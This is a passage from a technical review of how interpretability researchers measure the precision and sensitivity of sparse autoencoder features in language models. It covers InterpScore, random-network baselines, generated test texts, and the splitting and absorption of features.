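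Anthropic chose which measures to trust by training SAEs of different sizes and for different lengths of time, then keeping three measures that improved as the training loss fell. These included versions of both tests. This method assumes that lower loss means better features, which Anthropic believed from earlier experiments. It would rule out any measure that correctly showed that features had not improved as the loss fell. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, newer SAE designs scored better than the standard one, but the differences among the newer designs were probably too small for the tests to detect.

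### InterpScore and what eight passages can show

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, needed a score to compare ordinary SAEs with SAEs that encode whole passages at once. For each of 1,000 features per SAE, a judge receives an explanation and eight passages of 128 tokens. The feature is active on four of the passages and inactive on the other four. Write *r*⁺ for the share of active passages that the judge matches to the explanation, and *r*⁻ for the share of inactive passages that the judge rejects. The feature's score is their harmonic mean:

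$$I_f = \frac{2\,r_f^+\,r_f^-}{r_f^+ + r_f^-}$$

If both shares are zero, the score is zero. InterpScore is the average of *I* over all the sampled features, multiplied by 100.

Suppose the judge matches three of the four active passages and rejects all four inactive ones. Then *r*⁺ = 0.75, *r*⁻ = 1, and the score is 1.5 ÷ 1.75, or 0.86. If the judge matches only one active passage, the score falls to 0.4. The judge might match an explanation as vague as "English text" to all eight passages, giving *r*⁺ = 1 and *r*⁻ = 0. The harmonic mean is then zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

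Eight passages are far too few to establish that a feature has a false-positive rate of 1%. Even if a researcher picked four passages because they lacked the concept, a feature with that rate would have only a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of firing on at least one of them. The researcher would need 299 such passages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one false positive.

InterpScore also selects passages by whether the feature fired, so false alarms can appear only among the four active passages, and how often they do depends on the base rate. The earlier example feature, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, had a precision of 98.9% on a balanced test set and about 8% when the concept was rare. If the judge makes no mistakes and the active passages are a random sample of the feature's firings, all four will fit the explanation in 96% of tests on the balanced set, which can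 produce a perfect score. When the concept is rare, none of the four will fit in 71% of tests, which can produce a score of zero even though the false-positive rate is the same.

As with detection, the inactive passages will almost never include a miss when the concept is rare. If 1 passage in 1,000 contains the concept and the feature misses 80% of those, the chance that four random inactive passages include a miss is about 0.3%. This feature, with a sensitivity of 0.2, will therefore nearly always have a perfect *r*⁻.

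An individual feature's InterpScore is too coarse to rely on, but the average over 1,000 features is much steadier because it draws on 4,000 active and 4,000 inactive passages. This makes InterpScore useful for comparing dictionaries.

### High scores from random networks

If automated scores measured how well an SAE recovers what a language model has learned, they should fall sharply when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model and on several versions of it with random weights. One version used the model's weights from before training began. For another, they replaced every trained weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. They made a third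 the same way, but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

As a further control, they ran the trained model on meaningless input, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and computed fuzzing scores. They report the scores as AUROCs, the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

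On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the meaningless input were close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. The scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. On the 1-billion-parameter model, very small SAEs with four active features per token reconstructed the hidden states much less accurately than the standard SAEs but received similar scores.

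Random networks can produce explainable features because they still treat a given token consistently. The word "papers" always enters the network as the same vector, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on "papers" and on nothing else. Single-token features had also earned high scores in the shuffled-weight control that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023. To measure how common such features were, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens:

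$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here *p*ᵥ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *v*, across the examples used to explain the feature. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or 3 bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Among features from the random models, those that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have lower scores. Some features from the trained model fired on many different words (high entropy) and still had an explanation that fitted (a high score). These features can't be identified from an average score over the whole SAE.

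An example from Heap and colleagues also shows how badly a description can fit a simple feature. In one random model, a feature's strongest activations were all on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. The feature looks highly selective, but anyone testing it against that description would conclude that it was not.

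Heap and colleagues note that a random network does perform a basic computation, preserving or even sharpening the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this faithfully. They do not claim that SAEs trained on real models find nothing more than SAEs trained on random ones, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from the trained models. The results for language and chess may differ because rare words already correspond to particular meanings, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. Heap and colleagues recommend running a random baseline routinely and measuring abstractness separately.

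Wang and colleagues include a measure of the second kind. They sample 1,000 features at random and inspect ten strong activations of each, all from different documents. A feature passes if at least six of the ten share a stable meaning or function that a surface rule alone, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, cannot explain. In a standard BatchTopK SAE, 17.2% of features passed, compared with 34.8% in an SAE trained on averages over passages. This test would exclude the "papers" feature. Because it uses only strong activations, it doesn't estimate precision across a feature's full range.

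### The Goodfire audit of neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had believed. He had worked on OpenAI's 2023 effort to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. If he is right, the case for SAEs is weaker, since they were meant to replace neurons with something more interpretable.

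The essay's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately because they can respond to different text. According to passages quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's Substack, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

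These percentages show how many poles someone could make sense of, not how precise the poles are. A pole can qualify even if many of its activations are on something other than its main role. Mowshowitz's summary of the claim explicitly allows for offshoots and "some use of low-level activations". A feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge could plausibly pass such an audit.

The results also depend on what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", later "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and treats the result as one neuron with connected meanings. Under the definitions used for SAE features, if the neuron fired on "do it yourself", that would be a false alarm for the label "iy". A broader label could include the phrase, but would probably also cover text on which the neuron does not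 fire.

Cammarata's best-known example is from an image model, where one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These examples are more persuasive than a new label alone because they could have contradicted it.

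Coverage of the essay compared the 90% with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that the OpenAI project had interpreted in 2023. Mowshowitz objects that the two figures are not directly comparable. They describe different models, and the newer figure counts poles and allows for offshoots. Cammarata came closest to a direct comparison when he returned to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The model is the same as in 2023, but the tools and the standard for success have changed, so better understanding alone cannot explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%.

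Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also doubts that knowing a neuron's main function gives a complete picture, because the neuron may do something quite different in combination with other neurons.

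Goodfire has promised a technical companion paper. A useful control would be to run the same audit on random directions from the same model, because annotators in the 2021 BERT study found a shared pattern in 82% of the top-ranked sentence sets for random directions.

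## Finding the cases a feature misses, from 2024

Random passages seldom contain the text that a feature misses, so in July 2024 Anthropic had a language model search a large body of real text for examples. A year later, Tian and colleagues had a language model write new ones.

### Searching real text for a concept

Anthropic called its method dataset filtering. Claude reads a 128-token snippet and a short description of a concept, writes out its reasoning, and rates the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. The feature's sensitivity is the share of highly rated snippets on which it fires. Claude only has to recognise the concept, rather than invent all the ways it might come up, in realistic proportions.

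The researchers first compared ratings from several versions of Claude on snippets where the features were active. The ratings seldom differed by more than two points and agreed with human spot checks, although Claude 3 Haiku tended to give all-or-nothing ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated 160,000 snippets for each of the four concepts that Templeton and colleagues had graded for precision. Too few snippets were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature.

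The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions did not fire on most of the snippets that contained their concepts, even highly relevant ones. The brain sciences feature did not fire anywhere in a passage about why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue, which Claude rated 10 for relevance. The transit feature missed a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, and the tourism feature missed a description of Angkor Wat, both of which Claude rated 9.

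A feature counted as firing on a snippet if it was active on even one token, which is a lenient criterion. A feature that fired at random on 1% of tokens would be active in 72% of 128-token snippets (1 − 0.99¹²⁸), so some features could score well on this test by firing often. For each feature in the SAE, Anthropic counted the snippets rated 9 or 10 that activated it, and many features had higher counts than the three it had chosen. The top feature for brain science seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, which are not always about the brain. The top feature for transit had no clear interpretation. The top feature for tourist attractions responded to the history of such places and fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10, but it missed some with lower ratings.

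Some of the misses may be due to inaccurate labels. For the tourism feature, Claude rated passages for relevance to "Monuments and popular tourist destinations". The Angkor Wat passage is about a monument, but it deals mostly with religious symbolism and a twelfth-century invasion, so a feature for places that tourists visit could reasonably not activate on it. The miss on the nerve fibres passage is harder to explain this way.

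The judge's errors can distort the measured sensitivity more when the concept is rare. Suppose that 16 of the 160,000 snippets contain a concept and that Claude wrongly gives a high rating to 0.1% of the others. The filtered set would hold 16 real examples and about 160 false ones. A feature that fired on all the real examples and none of the false ones would appear to have a sensitivity of 9%. A stricter cutoff reduces this problem but leaves fewer examples to test.

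Anthropic also looked at which other features fired where the three features had not. One fired very close to the word "brain" in contexts where the brain sciences feature often did not fire. The 50 features that responded to the most snippets tended to fire on different groups of snippets. The researchers concluded that several features may together represent a broad topic, so the sensitivity of one feature does not show how well the whole SAE captures that topic. However, they could not account for every clear instance of a concept with a combination of interpretable features.

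### Word patterns in place of a label

A month before Anthropic's note, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested features against patterns of words in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They worried that explanations could be too broad. One unit in OpenAI's earlier work activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation covering every use of "stop" got a high simulation score. If tested on sentences containing "stop", the unit would miss most of them, although it responded consistently to something narrower.

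The 2024 method adapts one from *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes a unit by the short token sequences that activate it. The adapted version starts with up to 16 passages on which the feature fires.

1. Shorten each passage from the front, keeping the shortest ending that still activates the feature.
2. Replace the remaining tokens one at a time with a blank. If the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard, which any token can fill.
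3. Add a blank at the beginning to check whether the feature depends on the position of the text.

Checking the resulting patterns' predictions takes little compute. Gao and colleagues define precision as the share of pattern matches on which the feature fires, and recall as the share of the feature's firings that match a pattern. They measure recall on up to 16 further activating passages. As in the 2023 tests of neuron explanations, the terms swap when the feature, rather than the patterns, is treated as the detector, so the patterns' precision is the feature's sensitivity, or recall, and the patterns' recall is the feature's precision.

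For one feature that fired in passages about pranks and puns, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, meaning that the feature fired almost every time a pattern appeared, but the patterns covered only about half of what it responded to. For another feature, which fired within strings of digits, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05. The second feature may still be coherent, since a rule about numbers may not fit into a handful of short sequences.

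On GPT-2, features were generally easier to describe in this way when the SAE had more total features and fewer active at once. TopK SAEs had at least 1.5 times the recall of comparable ReLU SAEs but slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues took this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations.

The test suits features that depend on nearby words. In *Neuron to Graph*, the patterns predicted neurons well in the first two layers but generally did worse in deeper ones. Gao and colleagues also found SAE features in earlier layers easier to describe. No list of short sequences could cover neuroscience, so a neuroscience feature might fire on every match for its patterns and still miss most of the subject.

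### Writing new examples without a description

English descriptions can cover broader subjects, but a bad description can make a good feature seem to miss everything. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of bad descriptions. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to instructions for web development, but texts written from that description did not activate it. Texts written from a description that named the Dart programming language and some of its components activated it strongly. Neuronpedia described a second feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these cases to promote its own explanation method, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

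Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by never writing a description. They run two million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 examples for each feature. Ten are the strongest activations, and the other five are a sample that favours stronger activations. Each example contains the activating token with ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini sees all 15, with the active tokens marked, and writes ten new texts that should activate the feature. The prompt tells it to keep whatever the examples have in common and to vary only what they vary. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which the feature fires:

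$$S_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{feature } i \text{ fires on text } j\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it does not. In early trials, the new texts were less likely to activate the features when the team added automated descriptions to the prompt, apparently because some descriptions were too general. The method needs one request to a language model per feature, while Anthropic needed 160,000 ratings per concept for dataset filtering.

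The main test used an SAE with about a million features from GemmaScope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features at random, and 2,061 were suitable for the test. Most of these scored well. But 82 (about 6%) of the 1,347 with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24. Some features with high sensitivity and low interpretability scores looked interpretable to the researchers, who attributed the low scores to noise in the automated scoring.

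A feature that doesn't activate on a generated text has missed a case only if the text contains what the feature responds to. To check this, annotators compared one text at a time with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where the text came from. They judged 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real texts that had activated it, and 16 texts generated for some other feature.

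| Text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, feature silent | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples, one text unrelated |
| Real, feature active | 24 | 83% indistinguishable from the examples |
| Generated for another feature | 16 | All unrelated or weakly related |

The annotators could evidently recognise irrelevant text, and they found little wrong with the texts the features had missed. With only 24 real texts, though, the four-point gap is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 14 points in favour of the generated texts to 22 points against them. At least one annotator was an author of the paper, although the blinding limits how much that could matter. A feature might also depend on something readers don't notice, such as a difference in style between web text and text from GPT-4.1-mini.

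Tian and colleagues also checked that the model wasn't copying. For each pair of texts, they measured the longest shared sequence of tokens ending at the activating token. This sequence was at least five tokens long in 3.1% of comparisons between a generated text and a real example, 3.7% between two real examples, and 4.3% between two generated texts. The generated texts were therefore slightly less varied than the real ones.

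Most features can score well here even though Anthropic's three missed most of their concepts, because the two tests draw their examples from different places. Anthropic started from a label and looked for everything it covered, while Tian and colleagues started from the feature's activations and looked for similar texts. If a "harmful requests" feature fired on every request about weapons and on nothing else, its 15 examples and the ten new texts would all be about weapons, and it could score 1. The generated texts can expose gaps among cases that resemble the examples, but they can't show that a label is too broad. Anyone who plans to rely on a feature's label also needs a test that starts from the label.

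### Noise and exclusions

Ten texts give only a rough estimate of a feature's sensitivity. If the feature fires on five of them, the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.76. If it fires on all ten, the interval still extends down to 0.72. These intervals treat the texts as independent, but one request produces all ten, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Noise could account for some of the 82 features that scored 0.5 or below. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has a 3.3% chance of firing on five texts or fewer. If all 1,347 interpretable features had a sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would score 0.5 or below by chance. But only about 0.1 would be expected to score 0.2 or below, so chance cannot explain the 23 features that did.

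The position of the concept in the generated text is another source of error. In about 30% of the texts, the token meant to activate the feature had five or fewer tokens before it, and in 1.5% it was the first token, so its hidden state contained little or no context. Features failed more often on texts with these short openings, though most still activated. Eight features had a high interpretability score but a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that short openings may explain the zero sensitivity of three of them.

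The larger limitation is that many features were never tested. A feature needed at least 15 activating examples in the two million tokens, which excluded the rarest features. It also had to fire on at least 90% of its own examples after the team cut them to about 21 tokens. Without this second rule, a feature might fail on the new texts merely because the texts were too short. But the rule excluded 51% of features in GemmaScope SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million.

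Many of the excluded features probably need more than ten tokens of earlier text before they fire. A feature that tracks the subject of a long document could easily be among them, so the test gives the least information about the features for which persistence matters most. The exclusions also make the average sensitivity of a whole SAE very uncertain. In an SAE with a million features, the 21% that were not excluded had an average sensitivity of about 0.86. Depending on the other 79%, the average for all of them could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.97.

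### Sensitivity in wider dictionaries

Tian and colleagues also compared 29 GemmaScope SAEs of different widths. The average sensitivity of the features that passed the filters was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

This decline is too large to be noise from the small number of texts per feature. The averages for the widest SAEs come from roughly 485 features each, so even if those features varied as much as an average of 0.86 allows, the standard error would be about 0.016, well below the gap of around 0.07. The decline also remained when the team tried other cutoffs for the second filter, and when it reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones.

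The filters could still distort the size of the effect, because they removed more features from the wider SAEs. The true decline is steeper than measured if the excluded features are less sensitive than the rest, but it could be shallower if they are reliable features that need long contexts.

Tian and colleagues report the same decline in seven SAE designs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000. One was the Matryoshka SAE, designed to avoid problems that appear in large dictionaries. However, the paper's filtering statistics for these SAEs don't fit this claim well. They list average sensitivities between 0.978 and 0.987 for every group that passed the filter, with no clear decline from the narrowest to the widest. A mislabelled column could explain this, since the figures look like activation rates on the shortened examples, which the filter requires to be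 at least 0.9.

A wider SAE can divide one concept among more features, which can leave gaps in what each feature detects, for example through absorption. Gao and colleagues found that features in wider SAEs were easier to describe with word patterns, which is compatible with lower sensitivity. A feature that fires reliably on a few phrases is easy to describe this way, but it may miss other text that a reader would group with its examples.

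The effect of L0, the number of features active at once, is less settled. At a fixed width, Tian and colleagues found slightly higher sensitivity in SAEs with a higher L0. In their 2026 paraphrase experiments on GPT-2, Huang and colleagues found the opposite for rarer features, which survived less often as *k*, the number of features the SAE keeps, increased. The SAE design can't fully explain the disagreement, because Tian and colleagues saw their trend across several designs, including TopK. Unlike Tian and colleagues, Huang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of up to 64 tokens before applying the SAE, and they reported rare and common features separately. Averaging can change which features are kept, since a feature that is strong on one token may be weak in the average.

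Width made little difference in the GPT-2 experiments, but when Huang and colleagues widened an SAE on Gemma 2 9B from 16,384 to 65,536 features while holding *k* at 64, survival among the rarer features fell from 67.2% to 64.7%. This small drop is in the same direction as the GemmaScope trend.

### Tests of single features and groups in 2026

Tian and colleagues can show that a feature misses text resembling its examples, but not why. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that helps researchers decide whether the SAE or the explanation is at fault. The tool shows explanations from three language models beside three automated scores. Explanations can fail by omitting a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix, or a shared context, such as a topic. The SAE is at fault if a feature fires on unrelated text, or if two features divide one concept without a clear boundary.

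This kind of arbitrary split is hard to spot by examining one feature at a time. If two features each fire on a random half of mathematical vocabulary, both will have coherent examples and could score highly on interpretability. *DECODE* therefore has researchers compare pairs of similar features. Three experts used the tool on an SAE with 16,384 features, labelling a small number by hand while a classifier extended their labels to the rest. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among the explanations as a sign of reliability, but acknowledge that the language models may share biases. A generation test could also reveal an arbitrary split, because new texts about mathematics would contain terms from both halves.

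Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, looked for misses without any judge. They put a noun into a fixed sentence, such as "This is a shovel", and recorded the features active on the noun. They then added up to five compatible adjectives before it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so features for shovels should stay active. If *F*₀ is the set of features active on the noun alone and *F*ₖ is the set active on it after *k* adjectives, the lost share is

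$$R_k = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}$$

where the numerator counts the features in *F*₀ that are missing from *F*ₖ. If 40 features are active on "shovel" and 12 of them fall silent after "yellow", the lost share is 0.3.

In artificial data built from known features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the original features when the researchers added another. In language models, the set of active features changed in ways that did not match people's judgements of how much the concept had changed. Bolik and colleagues conclude that a phrase's features are not simply the features of its parts added together. However, a lost feature is not always a miss, since a feature for nouns that directly follow "a" should stop firing when an adjective comes between them. TopK SAEs also cannot pass this test in general, because once they reach their limit on active features, they must drop an old feature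 for every new one.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also examines changes across the whole set of active features. It identifies changes that recur when researchers alter a prompt in a controlled way, then checks whether they appear in new variants.

If several features share a concept, a researcher can treat them as one detector that fires whenever any of them does. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on game-playing agents, where concepts such as the shape of a piece have exact definitions. For each concept, the researchers selected every feature whose precision exceeded a threshold and measured the group's recall. Recall remained high as they raised the threshold, so groups of precise features still covered most cases. But a group can be less precise than any of its features, because the features often detect the same true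 cases while each adds different false alarms.

Combining features lowers precision more when the concept is rare. For example, if a concept is present in 1 input out of 1,000, a feature that detects 30% of cases with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of about 23%. Ten such features together detect 97% of cases if their detections are independent, but if their false alarms are also independent, the group's false-positive rate is about 1% and its precision falls to 9%.

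## Why features leave gaps: splitting and absorption

The Arabic-script feature had a gap where another Arabic feature fired instead. Gaps like this result from training, which rewards an SAE for reconstructing each hidden state with few active features. When one concept always accompanies another, the SAE can often activate one fewer feature by using the more specific concept's feature to represent both.

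### Splitting

As a dictionary gets wider, several specific features often replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. A narrow SAE might have one feature for punctuation, while a wider one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out that the wider SAE may then have no feature for punctuation in general, even if the language model uses that category. The punctuation direction remains only as part of each specific feature's decoder direction.

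A cost comparison in *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. Suppose an SAE pays a penalty λ for each active feature, plus the squared reconstruction error. A hidden state contains *k* members of a family, such as *k* kinds of fruit. Each member consists of a direction that the whole family shares and a part of its own with length α. If the SAE uses *k* specific features, it pays λ*k* and makes no error. If it uses one general feature, it pays λ but loses the individual parts, an error of α²*k*. The general feature is cheaper only when

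$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

When *k* = 1, the specific feature costs λ and the general one costs λ + α², so the specific feature is cheaper whatever the penalty. A token is rarely a comma and a question mark at once, so an SAE with room for a feature for each has little reason to keep a general one. In synthetic data, TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. (Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the case where the general feature replaces the specific ones, which is the reverse of the usual meaning.)

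Features that have split can still be easy to use. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a GemmaScope SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to label, and a researcher who wants all words that start with the letter, in either case, can combine them.

### Absorption with two features

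In absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing on the cases that a specific feature covers. Chanin and colleagues prove that sparsity encourages this for two concepts that form a hierarchy. Suppose the concepts are maths and algebra, and every algebra text is also a maths text. Let **m** and **a** be perpendicular unit vectors for the two concepts. The hidden state is **m** for maths without algebra and **m** + **a** for algebra. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of **m** the algebra feature has absorbed.

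| | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Maths feature** | **m** − δ**a** | **m** |
| **Algebra feature** | **a** | **a** + δ**m** |

On a maths text without algebra, the maths feature has an activation of 1 and the algebra feature is silent, so the SAE rebuilds **m** exactly. On an algebra text, the maths feature's activation is (**m** − δ**a**)·(**m** + **a**) = 1 − δ, and the algebra feature's is 1. The reconstruction is

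$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{m} + (\mathbf{a} + \delta\,\mathbf{m}) = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, but the activations on an algebra text add up to 2 − δ. A penalty on total activation is therefore lowest at δ = 1, where the maths feature does not activate on any algebra text.

Suppose 25% of texts are about maths and 5% are about algebra. Full absorption lowers the average total activation from 0.30 to 0.25. The maths feature still has a precision of 100%, but its sensitivity falls to 80%. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these proportions, and it learned this pattern. When the two concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned a correct feature for each.

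In the proof, the algebra feature's decoder direction can grow longer without increasing the penalty. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet does increase with length, but absorption still lowers it, from 2 to √2 (about 1.41) on each algebra text. TopK designs have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their *k* places for another feature that can reduce the error. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE.

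Someone who reads the examples that activate the maths feature will find geometry, calculus and arithmetic, and will reasonably label the feature "maths". More examples of the same kind won't reveal that it doesn't respond to algebra. Even the generation test that Tian and colleagues devised could miss the gap, because its new texts imitate examples that contain no algebra. The gap may not exist in the language model itself. It comes from the sparsity term in the SAE's loss, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that only the reconstruction term relates directly to the model's behaviour.

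Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept vary, its feature still fired weakly alongside the specific one, with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1. It did not fire when the general concept was at three-quarters of its usual strength. Whether partial absorption counts as a miss depends on the threshold. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. In another experiment, the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, and the general feature's activation still dropped from 1 to 0.67 when both were present.

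### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues chose a concept they could check on every token, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with worked examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They also trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier based on a single direction in the hidden state. The probe shows whether the hidden state contains information about that letter, and its direction can be compared with those of SAE features.

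No single feature in any GemmaScope SAE matched the probe's F1 score. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low sensitivity in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

One feature in layer 3 appeared to detect words that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of the first feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "S" direction to the hidden state.

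The team tested whether the model used that contribution by ablating each active feature in turn, which means setting it to zero. They measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average for the other letters. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. Ablating this feature had little effect when they removed the probe's direction from it beforehand. The model was therefore relying on the "short" feature for the information that the word starts with "S".

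Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a general measurement:

1. Find the main features for a letter. A feature joins the set if adding it raises the F1 of a small classifier by more than 0.03, so features that split a letter between them all count.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main feature is silent.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active feature. A token counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

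The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly, so it leaves out misses with no clear substitute. It also leaves out cases where several features share the absorption or the main feature still fires weakly, which is why Chanin and colleagues consider it a conservative estimate.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates varied greatly from letter to letter and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The effect of width fits the derivation, since a wider dictionary has a larger number of specific features that can take over cases from a general one. Jakub Dvořák repeated the first-letter measurement on GemmaScope SAEs with about 16,000 features in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (August 2026). The absorption rate was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and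 1.0% at an L0 of 445.

### Replacing ablation with projection

The ablation test stops working by about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has by then copied the first letter from the word to the position where it outputs its answer. Ablating a feature on the word then has little effect, even if that feature carries the letter.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs, therefore replaced ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. If **p** is the probe's direction, the share of the hidden state's "S" component that feature *j* supplies is

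$$\text{share}_j = \frac{f_j(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{p})}{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}}$$

If the hidden state has a component of 10 along the probe's direction and the "short" feature contributes 5 of that, the feature's share is 0.5. According to the project's online documentation (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a feature absorbs a token if its share is at least 0.4 and its cosine similarity with the probe is at least 0.025. The 2025 version also counts partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together.

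The similarity requirement is weak. In a space as large as Gemma 2 2B's, about one in nine random directions would pass it. The test depends mostly on the share, which measures how much of a direction a feature supplies but not whether the model uses it.

An SAE may also have a low absorption rate because many of its features never fire, which would leave fewer specific features to absorb anything. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs, but after they improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. They believe the earlier SAEs had scored well because of these inactive features.

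### The dispute over capital letters

Almost everything known about absorption rates comes from studies of spelling. Dvořák applied both metrics to another property, whether a word starts with a capital letter, and got conflicting results. He counted tokens on which a single feature replaced the main ones.

| Test for capitalisation | Rate | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 12% | 130 tokens |
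| Projection with a random direction | 3% | control |
| Ablation, Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 727 tokens |
| Ablation, Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 273 tokens |

Dvořák concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption for capitalisation. He ruled out two simpler explanations for the ablation metric's rate of zero. Gemma 2 9B could identify capitalised words with 91% accuracy, so the model was not failing the task. The ablation metric also detected absorption for spelling at the same layer, at a rate of 4.5%. When he made the spelling task harder until accuracy fell to about 90%, the rate was still between 1.7% and 3.5%.

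The two metrics measure different things, however, and an ablation score of zero doesn't show that the general feature has no gaps. If several features represent capitalisation together, as Dvořák suggests is probably the case, removing any one of them may barely change the model's answer. Chanin and colleagues' procedure runs ablation only on tokens that the main features have already missed. Anyone using those features as detectors would miss these tokens, whether or not a single other feature explains them.

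A low ablation rate can be partly due to the model being bad at the task. In Dvořák's spelling tests, the ablation rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection rate stayed near 60%.

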